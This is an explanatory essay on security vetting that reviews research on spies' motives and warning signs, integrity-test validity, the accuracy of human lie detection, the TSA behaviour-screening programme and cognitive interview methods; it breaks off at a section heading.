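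Debt is the leading ground for refusing a clearance, and 68 of the 209 spies had reported trouble with debt before they began. That supports treating debt as a possible motive, although spies could also want money for other reasons. Ames first said he had wanted $50,000 to pay his debts, but later said the money had shown he was not a failure. Espionage was an unreliable way to pay off debt. Of the 172 people whose payments are known, 94 received nothing, about half of them because the authorities stopped them first.

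Adjudicators also ask whether anyone could use a person's secrets to blackmail them. Coercion was the main motive in only five cases, all begun before 1980. Herbig explains that Soviet-bloc services used to threaten people's relatives in Eastern Europe or threaten to expose homosexuals, and that both threats lost most of their force. The record since 1980 gives little sign that blackmail produces spies, but it cannot show whether that is partly because adjudicators turned away the people who were easiest to blackmail.

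### Life crises and silent colleagues

Nicholson blamed a bitter and expensive divorce for his decision to sell secrets. Weinmann began planning to desert when his fiancée returned his ring. Herbig describes a two-step explanation by the researcher Terence Thompson that fits such cases. In his account, a personal problem builds over months while the person considers espionage and resists it. Then a further event, perhaps another lawyer's bill, pushes the person to act.

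Herbig's 2008 report found that 57 of 173 spies, or 33 percent, had gone through a crisis in the six to eight months before they began spying. The count included happy upheavals, such as a new relationship, as well as divorces and deaths. The true share may be higher, because newspapers do not report every event in a spy's private life.

The figure lacks a comparison with loyal employees. If a third of them also go through such a crisis in any eight months, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a crisis does not help predict who will spy. If only a ninth do, the ratio is 3, which would be useful, but nearly everyone in such a crisis would still be innocent. The database records about three new spies a year, while more than four million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in 2019. If only 1 percent of them divorced in a year, security officers would have over 40,000 divorces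 to consider.

About 80 percent of the spies in the 2002 report had shown at least one behaviour that the adjudicative guidelines treat as a concern, such as heavy drinking or financial irresponsibility. Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that these behaviours cannot predict espionage by themselves, because they are common among cleared people and spies are rare. An Air Force study of 23 cases from 1988, which they summarise, found no profile of a likely spy. Many of the 23 seemed to differ from their colleagues mainly in having taken an opportunity to spy.

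There were sometimes more warning signs once the spying had begun. People around the spies noticed unexplained wealth in 44 of the 209 cases, and a radical change in behaviour, before or during the espionage, in 29. Some of these observations led to arrests, but others went unreported and the spying continued. Walker's former wife knew about his spying for years before she told the FBI in 1984.

PERSEREC has studied this reluctance. In a 1994 poll, Americans divided evenly between those who would report a colleague's security violation at once and those who would first tell the colleague to stop. Cleared staff have a duty to report, but few did. In later focus groups, employees said they would report something serious and clearly connected to security, such as a colleague keeping classified papers at home. They were less willing to report drinking or a troubled marriage. That reluctance is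 easy to defend, because such troubles are only weak evidence of espionage.

The observations in the database are also shaped by hindsight. After an arrest, colleagues remember the spy's new car and tell a reporter about it, but nobody collects similar reports about people who stayed loyal.

### Does this mean that initial vetting fails?

Most spies were probably loyal when officials vetted them, which could explain why initial vetting fails. Many began spying in middle age, often after a crisis or grievance that arose long after they were hired, and researchers have found few who joined in order to spy. But their loyalty at the time of vetting is an inference, based on the lack of any sign of an earlier plan and partly on what spies said after their arrest, when they had reason to present themselves as good employees who had gone wrong.

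The database leaves out most of the would-be spies whom vetting stopped, so it doesn't show that vetting fails. Shriver is in it only because prosecutors charged him. If the CIA had simply rejected his application, he would have been left out too.

Suppose that 100 people apply for clearances in order to spy, and vetting stops 90 of them. Over the following decades, 190 employees who were loyal when they joined also turn to espionage, and the FBI catches all 200 spies. Of the spies in the database, 10, or 5 percent, would have joined intending to spy. The database would look the same if only 10 would-be spies had applied and vetting had stopped none. A low share of infiltrators could therefore result from either excellent or useless vetting.

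The database also omits spies whom nobody has caught. Infiltrators may be especially common among them, because infiltrators have professional training and show no sudden change in behaviour for a colleague to notice. Velazquez and Montes practised for polygraph tests in Cuba before they advanced in their government careers. When Herbig and Wiskoff wrote in 2002 that very few people seek access in order to spy, the cases of Velazquez and the Myerses were not yet public. The FBI did not arrest Victor Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia, until 2023. He pleaded guilty to acting as an agent of Cuba, and prosecutors said he had worked for Cuba since at least 1981, the year he joined the State Department.

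These objections do not affect a narrower conclusion, that even perfect vetting at the start of a career could not have detected an intention that Nicholson or Kadish formed years later. Herbig and Wiskoff therefore recommended more effort to reassess people who already have access. Continuous vetting is based on the same reasoning.

The database gives little reason for confidence that later checks can find the few who turn to espionage. To learn which warning signs are worth following up, PERSEREC would need to compare the spies in its database with loyal employees of the same age, in similar jobs, who had the same debts and divorces. The agencies already hold that information in their investigation files.

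## Do integrity tests predict theft and other misconduct at work?

People who scored poorly on integrity tests misbehaved more often at work, but the tests predict recorded theft only weakly. In several studies, employers tested applicants, hired them regardless of their scores, and recorded whom they later caught stealing. Researchers have not checked clearance decisions this way. PERSEREC, which built the espionage database, also commissioned a major review of the research on integrity tests.

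### Two kinds of test

Integrity tests are written questionnaires, given mostly to applicants for less skilled jobs such as shop clerk. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, describes two kinds.

On overt tests, applicants answer direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing, how easy it is to get away with theft, and how many of their acquaintances would never steal. Some overt tests also include questions about what the applicant has stolen.

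Personality-based tests have a disguised purpose. Applicants answer questions such as how often they blush or make the bed, or whether they enjoy taking risks. The tests' publishers aim to measure traits such as reliability, which they expect to predict absence and rule-breaking as well as theft.

Written integrity tests existed by the 1920s, but for decades few employers used them, and many preferred the polygraph. According to the legal website FindLaw, employers gave an estimated four million polygraph tests a year, 70 to 80 percent of them to select staff. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 then barred most private employers, though not government agencies, from giving polygraph tests to applicants. Written tests were a legal substitute, and a machine could score them cheaply. By 1990 some 6,000 organisations were giving up to five million written tests a year.

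Some employers also hoped that testing would protect them from lawsuits over negligent hiring. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted it would, because most of those lawsuits concern violence and few integrity tests are marketed as predicting it.

### What the reviews found

The main evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt assembled 665 validity coefficients from more than 180 studies and other reports. Of these, 443 concerned counterproductive work behaviour, meaning conduct that harms the employer, such as theft, absence, drug use and violence. Those 443 averaged 0.47 after statistical corrections. They published the work in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*.

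That average combines very different kinds of study. For hiring decisions, the most useful studies test job applicants and compare their scores with misconduct that the employer later records. In these studies, the coefficient was 0.39 for overt tests and 0.29 for personality-based tests. For recorded theft alone, it was only 0.13 for overt tests, and there was no figure for personality-based tests.

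Undetected theft may have lowered the 0.13 correlation, but Ones and colleagues calculated that correcting for even very unreliable theft records would raise it only to 0.20. They suspected that overt tests measure conscientiousness rather than a specific tendency to steal, because the tests predicted general misconduct better than theft.

Twenty years later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) used 104 studies chosen by stricter standards. Its estimates were lower, especially for misconduct reported by someone other than the employee.

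| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All counterproductive work behaviour | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct reported by the employee | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct from other sources | 0.32 | 0.15 (employer's records), 0.11 (other people's reports) |
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The lower figures started a dispute. *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, 2012) objected that the new review used only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) argued that the review had confirmed a meaningful link with misconduct and that its cautious conclusions came from its limited scope. *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*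 (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) replied that only about 30 percent of the earlier studies the reviewers could obtain met their standards.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to find out why the two reviews disagreed but could not. They judged both reviews to be of high quality and thought it unlikely that the different standards, the statistical corrections or chance explained the gap. Neither review gave enough information for an outsider to redo the analysis.

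### Why the estimates vary so much

Both reviews found the strongest results when employees reported their own misconduct, partly because the same person supplies both the test answers and the report. Someone who wants to look good can deny approving of theft and also deny having stolen, so the two answers agree even if both are false. Ones and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.99 between overt tests and employees' admissions of general misconduct. A correlation that high suggests that the two questionnaires measured nearly the same thing, or that the corrections were too large. Researchers also collected all these admissions at about the same time as the test scores, so the correlation is weak evidence that the tests predict future conduct.

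Employers' records have the opposite weakness, because they miss most misconduct. In a survey of more than 9,000 American employees, described by the Office of Technology Assessment, 35 percent of those in retail admitted theft, broadly defined. Most of this was misuse of staff discounts, while 6.6 percent admitted taking merchandise. Employers in the studies of detected theft caught only 2 to 10 percent of their staff stealing. If a test flags a thief whom nobody catches, that correct result counts as an error. The true coefficient for general misconduct therefore probably lies between the 0.15 for records and the 0.42 for self-reports.

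A second possible cause is who did the research. For job performance, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average coefficient of 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in other studies. This is not direct evidence that publishers overstate the link with theft. Publishers may also have run better studies, with easier access to employers.

Still, publishers profit from good results and can choose which ones to release. When the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the field in 1990, publishers or people associated with them had done nearly all the research. Ones and colleagues found almost no difference between published and unpublished coefficients, which is somewhat reassuring, but they could not check results that publishers never supplied. Publishers remain active in the field. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller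 and colleagues, 2026) has four authors, three of whom work for the test publisher Hogan.

Statistical corrections are a third cause. The simpler correction adjusts for unreliable measurement of the outcome, such as ratings on which supervisors often disagree. Researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so with a reliability of 0.52, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35.

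The other correction is for range restriction. If a shop hires only people with high scores, researchers can follow only employees whose scores are similar. The test then seems to predict less well than it would among all applicants. To correct for this, researchers compare the spread of applicants' scores with that of employees' scores and raise the coefficient accordingly, in this example from 0.35 to 0.41.

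Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, showed that researchers had often misapplied this correction. They had taken large correction factors from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of existing employees too. Employers had chosen those employees by some other method, such as an interview, which hardly narrows the spread of test scores unless it correlates strongly with the test.

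Sackett and colleagues' reanalysis changed the estimate for integrity tests less than the estimates for some other hiring methods. For job performance, they accepted the correction behind the older estimate of 0.41 because it came from studies of applicants, and a better formula raised that estimate to 0.44. They averaged this with 0.18 from the newer review to get 0.31. Before any correction, the older figure was 0.25 and the newer one was 0.11, so the corrections did not create the gap.

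Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the coefficient of 0.31 in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, but stressed how much results vary by workplace. They estimated that the coefficient would be below 0.05 in about one setting in ten.

These re-estimates concern job performance, but the same criticism applies to the 0.47 for misconduct, because Ones and colleagues corrected studies of both applicants and employees for range restriction. Removing that correction entirely would reduce the 0.47 to about 0.40, still above the newer review's 0.32.

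### What a coefficient means for hiring

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a chain of shops, and 50 of them would commit serious theft if hired. The chain rejects the 200 with the lowest scores. The table shows the expected results for validity coefficients of 0.15 and 0.30, compared with rejecting 200 people at random.

| Outcome | Lottery | Coefficient of 0.15 | Coefficient of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
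| Future thieves rejected | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Future thieves hired | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 190 | 185 | 180 |
| Honest applicants hired | 760 | 765 | 770 |

Compared with the lottery, the weaker test reduces the number of thieves hired by an eighth and the stronger test by a quarter. The tests are cheap, so either could be worth buying for a large chain. But most of the thieves still get jobs, and at least nine out of ten rejected applicants are honest.

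The calculation assumes that test scores and the tendency to steal both follow bell curves, that the coefficient is the correlation between the two, and that the 50 applicants with the strongest tendency become thieves. A raw correlation with a yes-or-no record of theft is usually much lower when few people steal. If 0.15 and 0.30 were raw correlations instead, the tests would reject about 21 and 35 of the 50 thieves. Reviews often convert raw correlations to the first kind, as Ones and colleagues did for 122 of their coefficients.

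In the largest of five theft studies examined by the Office of Technology Assessment, an employer tested 3,790 people and hired them all, though 59 percent had failed. It later caught 91 of them for dishonesty, of whom 75 had failed the test. The employer caught 3.4 percent of those who failed and 1.0 percent of those who passed. The raw correlation was only about 0.08, equivalent to about 0.29 on the scale used in the table.

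In the five studies, all by test publishers, 73 to 97 percent of the people who failed were never caught stealing. Some of them had probably stolen without being detected, but many must have been honest. The agency concluded that the research did not clearly support or refute the claim that the tests predict dishonesty. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) replied in *Integrity Testing* that the agency's report might mislead businesses and legislatures.

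Ones and colleagues made a stronger reply about the rejected honest applicants. An employer with more applicants than jobs must turn away some honest people whatever method it uses, and a valid test turns away fewer of them than a lottery. The table supports this when the chain has 800 jobs to fill. But if the chain would otherwise have hired all 1,000 applicants, the test denies jobs to 180 or more honest people in order to exclude 15 or 20 thieves.

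The reply also covers only one employer at a time. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that a reliable test would reject the same honest person at one employer after another. Interviewers make mistakes too, but different interviewers are less likely to make the same mistake about the same person.

### Faking and coaching

Applicants can often guess which answers an employer wants, especially on an overt test. But studies of real applicants already include the usual amount of faking, and scores still predicted recorded misconduct, with coefficients of 0.39 and 0.29. Faking does the most harm when dishonest applicants fake more than honest ones, because the ranking stays the same if everyone's score rises by the same amount.

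Applicants seem less willing than employees to admit what they have done, as Ones and colleagues suggest. The correlation between overt tests and admissions of general misconduct was 0.46 among applicants and 0.99 among employees.

Honesty can also count against an applicant. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of someone who hides a past theft on one test, later reforms, and could then score worse on the next test for admitting it.

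There is less evidence on coaching. The studies of ordinary applicants did not measure how well a test works on people trained to pass it. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that applicants might learn over time to answer more skilfully, which would make results from older studies too favourable.

### Why the results do not carry over to espionage

Retail and other service businesses supplied 503 of the 665 coefficients in the PERSEREC review. Misconduct is common in such workplaces, so researchers can compare many offenders with many other employees. Espionage is too rare for such comparisons. At the rate in PERSEREC's database, a group of 3,790 cleared employees would produce about one known case every 350 years.

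The tests also predict broad misconduct better than they predict theft alone, and espionage is an even narrower offence. *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026), a synthesis, treats aggression, theft and dishonesty as forms of a general tendency rooted partly in personality. This tendency may contribute to some espionage, but signs of it are also common among loyal employees.

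Other spies were diligent workers. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, might well have scored highly on a test of conscientiousness. A foreign intelligence service that coaches its recruits for the polygraph could also coach them for a questionnaire.

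## How well can people tell when someone is lying?

People who watch a stranger speak and judge whether the stranger is lying are right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Police officers and other professionals do no better than students. Job interviewers have to make this kind of judgement, as do investigators who interview an applicant, her neighbours and her colleagues.

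### The standard experiment

Researchers ask volunteers, usually students, to make some true and some false statements, for example about their opinions or something they have seen. Strangers then watch recordings and label each statement true or false. Normally, half of the statements are lies.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 published and unpublished reports of experiments in which people judged whether statements were true, with 24,483 judges in total. In a typical study, 41 judges each watched 16 statements lasting a little under a minute. Across the studies, judges correctly identified an average of 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the truths.

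The judges therefore said "lie" to 47 percent of the lies and 39 percent of the truths, so a verdict of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A listener who thinks there is an even chance that someone is lying should raise that to about 55 percent after such a verdict, and one who starts at 10 percent should move to about 12 percent. A verdict of "truthful" is just as weak, and would lower a starting estimate of 10 percent to about 9 percent.

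Among the 292 groups of judges that labelled statements true or false, average accuracy ranged from 31 to 73 percent. The extreme scores came from groups that made few judgements, while the groups that made thousands all scored close to the overall average of 54 percent. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the occasional high score was most likely luck.

Seeing the speaker made little difference to judges' accuracy. They were right about 54 percent of the time with sound and pictures, 53 percent with sound alone and 50.5 percent with pictures alone. Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who watched and listened.

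### Skill, experience and confidence

*Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (Bond and DePaulo, 2008), which covered 247 samples, found that people differ very little in their ability to detect lies. A judge who labels only 16 statements can score well by luck, so Bond and DePaulo estimated how much scores would vary if everyone had the same ability. Chance explained nearly all the variation. The real differences in ability had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, and the best judges scored no higher than chance would produce among people of equal ability. An agency therefore has little reason to expect that it can find a few gifted interviewers for its difficult cases.

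Judges differed more in how readily they believed people than in how well they detected lies. Some speakers looked honest whether or not they were lying. The outcome of an interview may therefore depend more on the applicant's manner than on the interviewer's skill.

Experience does not seem to help either. In 19 studies, professionals such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors assessed the same statements as other people, and the two groups did not reliably differ in accuracy. Across the wider literature, professionals were slightly more suspicious, calling 52 percent of statements true, compared with 56 percent for everyone else.

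An interviewer's confidence is no guide to whether the interviewer is right. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy in 18 samples, which is not distinguishable from zero. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which observers judged interviews with people who had committed a mock crime and people who truthfully denied one. Observers trained to spot lies using the Reid technique, an interrogation method widely taught to American police, were less accurate and more confident than untrained observers.

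### Weak cues or wrong cues?

People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because lying leaves few signs to find. In a survey of 58 countries, people in 51 named avoiding eye contact more often than any other sign of lying. But a 2003 review led by Bella DePaulo found practically no link between eye contact and lying in 32 studies. These findings made looking for the wrong signs a popular explanation.

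Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the two explanations. They measured accuracy as the correlation between whether speakers were lying and whether judges thought so, which was 0.21. They then split it into three factors:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

- The 0.36 is how well a statistical formula can predict lying from the speaker's behaviour.
- The 0.63 is how well a similar formula can predict the judges' verdicts from that behaviour. It would be 1 if judges used the cues with perfect consistency.
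- The 0.93 is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if judges rely on the cues that really do accompany lying.

If judges chose and weighted the cues perfectly, the last factor would rise to 1, but accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. The first factor, which measures how well the cues reveal the truth, averages about 0.80 in studies of other human judgements. If behaviour revealed lies that well, the same judges would reach an accuracy of 0.47. Accuracy is therefore low mainly because the cues are weak.

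Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 by dividing the accuracy figure by the other two, which came from different sets of studies. They assumed that the errors of the two formulas were unrelated. Under a different assumption, based on research into other judgements, the figure would be between 0.73 and 0.86, and weak cues would still be the larger problem.

The result also implies that people do not know how they judge others. Their verdicts correlated only weakly with eye contact (−0.15), despite what they told survey researchers. They were much more likely to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or whose stories seemed implausible (0.47).

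Even the better cues separate liars from truth-tellers poorly. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, lists the cues that researchers had studied at least ten times. One of the two largest differences was that lies contained fewer details (*d* = 0.30). If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen truthful statement has more detail than a randomly chosen lie only about 58 percent of the time. Liars' voices were slightly higher-pitched (*d* = 0.21), and liars smiled as often as truth-tellers.

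Despite these averages, single studies often find strong cues. Levine cites a later analysis by Hartwig and Bond in which the best combination of cues in each study sorted about 68 percent of statements correctly. But a cue that works in one study often fails in the next, or indicates truthfulness instead. In one experiment that Levine helped to run, three of four cues that earlier research had linked to lying were more common in the truthful statements. A formula fitted to one set of recordings can use the cues that happen to work there, but an interviewer meeting a new applicant does not know which cues will work.

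Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, argue that the methods of an influential review do not justify the sweeping claim that nonverbal behaviour does not indicate deception. Their caution is reasonable, since an average near zero could hide a cue that works in particular conditions. But Levine notes that the later Hartwig and Bond analysis found no advantage for any of the conditions that the main theories propose, such as high stakes. Anyone who sells or uses a list of signs needs to show that the signs work on new people in the intended setting.

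### Can people learn to do better?

Teaching people which cues to look for has produced small gains in accuracy. In one of three meta-analyses that Levine summarises, trained judges averaged 58 percent and untrained judges 54 percent. In another, training raised accuracy on lies from 49 to 55 percent but lowered it on truths from 58 to 56 percent. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from judges becoming more suspicious.

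In 2005, Levine and colleagues tested whether training improves lie detection, using a course on irrelevant cues as a placebo. Judges with no training scored 50 percent, those who took the placebo course 56 percent, and those who learned valid cues 58 percent. The valid course had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers had chosen its cues by examining the recordings used in the test. A course based on earlier research did not improve accuracy.

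Practice with feedback can produce larger gains on one kind of lie. In *Producing Deception Detection Expertise*, Blair, Levine and Vasquez (2015) showed 19 graduate students videos of people saying whether they had cheated in an exam, and told them the truth after each one. Over five sets of videos, the students' accuracy rose from about 69 percent to about 89 percent. It fell to 46 percent on a sixth set, which showed people denying a mock robbery, so what the students had learned about exam cheating did not carry over. Vetting interviewers also rarely get this kind of feedback.

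### Believing people by default

Judges in these experiments call about 56 percent of statements true, although only half are. Researchers call this tendency truth bias. It is probably stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody asks listeners to consider whether each statement is a lie.

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it is true. They begin to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction with known facts or a warning from someone else. Most statements are honest, so believing by default is usually right and saves effort, but it lets an occasional liar succeed. The theory also holds that people detect lies mainly by checking what was said against evidence, not by watching how the speaker behaves.

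In research on how people discover lies in everyday life, participants asked to recall a lie they had uncovered rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from other people. A background investigator who compares an applicant's answers with records uses the same kind of evidence.

Judges identify truths more accurately than lies, so their overall accuracy depends on what share of the statements are lies. The table applies Bond and DePaulo's averages to three cases.

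| Share of statements that are lies | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "true" | Chance that a verdict of "lying" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 48% | 10% | 92% |

The judge's ability is the same in every row. When lies are rare, the judge's overall score is higher, but most accusations are false, and believing everyone would produce far fewer mistakes.

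Judee Burgoon, whose own theory concerns deception in conversation, objects that such a model is "a description not an explanation" (*Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*). She is right about the arithmetic, which gives the same results whatever causes truth bias. The standard experiment is also a poor test of truth-default theory, because telling judges that some statements are lies removes the default. The table also assumes that judges stay equally trusting as lies become more common, but real interviewers may become more suspicious.

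Talking to someone may increase the bias toward believing them. In five studies, people judged a speaker more truthful when they took part in the conversation than when they watched it. They were no better at telling lies from truths when they took part.

### Do the experiments underestimate people?

The most common criticism of this research is that laboratory lies are trivial. A student who lies about liking a film has little to lose, while an applicant who hides a crime may feel fear or guilt that an observer could notice.

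Bond and DePaulo found mixed evidence that lies and truths are easier to tell apart when speakers are motivated to be believed. In 20 studies that varied this motivation, judges were slightly more accurate about the motivated speakers (a *d* of 0.17). Across the literature, motivation made no clear difference to accuracy, but it did make people look less honest, whether or not they were lying. When judges saw only pictures, they believed 54 percent of unmotivated speakers and 47 percent of motivated ones. An honest applicant who badly needs a clearance may therefore look suspicious.

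People can miss a lie even when the stakes are high. *The truth about lies* (2010) recounts how Michael White, a Canadian who had killed his pregnant wife in 2005, appealed on television for her safe return. His wife's mother later said that he had "fooled us all". One case cannot show how often such lies succeed, but it shows that strong emotion and a terrible secret do not always give a liar away.

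A more serious criticism is that the judges only watch a short recording. They cannot ask questions, check facts or point out a contradiction, all of which an investigator can do.

Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, let experts question the people they were judging. According to Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, 33 students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The researcher left the room, giving them a chance to look at the answers, and four students cheated. An experienced interrogator then questioned each student for about four minutes, asking how they had known the answers, how someone might cheat, and what their partner would say. He correctly judged whether each of the 33 students had cheated.

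In a second experiment, five American federal agents conducted 89 interviews. The student or the partner had cheated in 40 of the cases. The agents correctly judged whether there had been cheating in 87 of the 89 interviews (97.8 percent). Students who later watched 36 of the recordings were right 93.6 percent of the time.

These figures are far above 54 percent, but most of the accuracy came from confessions. In the first experiment, all four cheats confessed. The interrogator could also have been right 88 percent of the time by calling everyone honest, since 29 of the 33 were. In the second experiment, the agents got confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating, and no innocent student confessed. Someone who believed every confession and every denial would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93 percent.

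The agents' own judgement therefore added four correct answers, which is still impressive for the interviews without a confession. If the agents judged every confession case correctly, they were right in at least 53 of the other 55 interviews and caught at least four of the six cheats who did not confess. But six cheats are too few to establish how well the agents can detect a determined liar.

Aldert Vrij, Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin replied that the results were an artefact of the method, because the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly. Levine and Blair (2018), in *Accurate expert deception detection*, disagreed, arguing that high accuracy is possible when an interviewer can ask about revealing facts and encourage an honest confession, and that investigators can often do both. To show that expertise was responsible, researchers would need to find that untrained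 people did worse when questioning similar students.

The dispute matters less for vetting, because vetting interviewers seldom have the same advantages. The agents asked about one known event, but a vetting interviewer usually has to screen for any wrongdoing. The students also risked little by confessing to cheating in a quiz, while a spy who confesses may go to prison.

In *Cues to Deception and Ability to Detect Lies* (2007), 68 police officers were equally accurate at telling lies from truths whichever of three interview styles they watched, but accusatory interviews led them to call more truthful people liars. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) review interrogation tactics that can lead innocent people to confess. Other researchers have developed less accusatory interviews designed to make lies easier to tell from truths.

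### The airport programme

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, ran the largest known attempt to find dangerous people by watching their behaviour. The programme was called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. Officers watched people in the queue and gave them points for supposed signs of stress, fear or deception. If a passenger got enough points, officers searched and questioned them further, and could then call the police.

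GAO reported in 2010 that officers had sent about 152,000 passengers for this extra screening between 2004 and 2008. Police arrested about 1,100 of them, or 0.7 percent, for reasons such as immigration offences, outstanding warrants and false documents. Nobody knew whether any of them was a terrorist. GAO also found that at least 16 people later accused of involvement in terrorist plots had travelled through airports with the programme, at least 23 times in total. These cases may not be failures of the programme, because nobody knew whether officers had watched those people or whether they had looked afraid. Someone who is not planning to attack that day's flight may have no reason to look afraid.

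By 2013, TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme since fully deploying it in 2007. GAO reviewed the science and found that people detect deception from behavioural signs no better than chance, or only slightly better. It also found that some officers referred passengers far more often than others, which suggested they were applying the signs differently. GAO recommended that TSA limit the programme's funding until it could show that the signs worked.

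The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, disagreed and cited its own 2011 study, in which the programme identified high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. GAO judged that study's design and data too weak to settle the matter. The study also counted outcomes such as arrests and false documents, and a programme that is good at finding people with false papers might not be able to find someone who intends to attack an aircraft.

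Levine reports a more direct test, a field trial in international airports. Researchers sent people posing as passengers through security with a false story. Agents trained to look for suspicious signs caught 3 percent of them, while those trained to question passengers about the content of their stories caught about two-thirds.

TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs and moved its specialist officers into ordinary screening jobs, where they could still use the list. In 2017 GAO examined the 178 sources that TSA cited to support the list, many of them news reports and opinion pieces. It found valid evidence for 8 of the 36 signs.

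## Which interview methods make lies easier to detect?

In the airport trial, agents who questioned passengers about their stories caught far more impostors than agents who looked for suspicious signs. Psychologists have built several interview methods on the same idea of asking questions that liars and honest people answer differently, instead of watching for nervousness. These methods work best when the interviewer has a known event to ask about and some evidence about it, but clearance interviewers often have neither.

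Vrij, Fisher and colleagues (2009), in *Increasing Cognitive Load in Interviews to Detect Deceit*, explain that older methods such as the most widely used polygraph test and a questioning method called the Behavior Analysis Interview are based on the assumption that liars fear detection, though honest people may be afraid too. *Outsmarting the Liars* instead proposes asking questions that add to the mental effort of lying. An honest person can answer from memory, while a liar has to invent an answer, keep it consistent with earlier ones and guess what the interviewer already knows.

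*Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) lists the cognitive approach, strategic use of evidence and the verifiability approach among the four most widely researched methods. An invented case shows how these three differ. A confidential report disappears from a locked laboratory room one Tuesday evening, and a technician says he was in the canteen from six to seven.

### The cognitive approach

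The interviewer first makes recall harder by asking the technician to describe his hour in the canteen backwards, from leaving to arriving. If he was there, he can work back through his memories, but if he invented the story, he probably rehearsed it forwards.

Next, the interviewer encourages the interviewee to say more. She is friendly, doesn't interrupt, and asks for everything he remembers, however trivial. *An evaluation of cognitive lie detection training* also lists copying the interviewee's manner and asking for drawings. An honest person usually has more to add, but a liar has to make up further details, each of which may contradict something he has already said.

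Finally, the interviewer asks questions the technician doesn't expect. Liars prepare answers to the questions they anticipate, so he is more likely to have an answer ready about what he ate than about who sat nearest the door. She asks him to sketch the room and mark where people were sitting, then judges whether his answers are vague or contradictory.

Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies of these techniques, 14 of which compared them directly with ordinary interviews.

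| Correctly identified | Ordinary interview | Cognitive approach |
|---|---|---|
| Truths | 57% | 67% |
| Lies | 47% | 67% |
| Truths and lies combined | 56% | 71% |

The combined figure of 71 percent is higher than both the figure for truths and the figure for lies. This would be impossible if all three came from the same judgements, so the combined figure must come from different studies or a different way of counting.

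Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) reanalysed the data in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection* and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that the meta-analysis had mixed two kinds of accuracy. In some studies, people judged whether the speaker was lying. In others, researchers measured features of each interview and used a statistical formula to sort the lies from the truths. An interviewer facing a new applicant has no such formula. They also found that accuracy in the ordinary interviews was unusually low, which made the new approach look better, and that the strongest support for it came from the least reliable data.

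A later meta-analysis, *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020), counted only human judges. Their average accuracy was 60 percent, but correcting for studies that probably went unpublished because of disappointing results lowered it to 55 percent, hardly better than the usual 54 percent.

Judges were right 76 percent of the time when researchers had told them what to look for, but only 52 percent of the time otherwise. The special questions therefore seem to help little if the interviewer doesn't know which differences to expect in the answers. The 76 percent may be too high, because Mac Giolla and Luke found signs of publication bias and large differences between studies. They also found too little research on liars who try to beat the method, though they remained optimistic about the method.

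Extra mental effort could also confuse honest people. Someone who really ate in the canteen may struggle to tell the story backwards, and an interviewer who expects only liars to struggle would then wrongly accuse them.

### Strategic use of evidence

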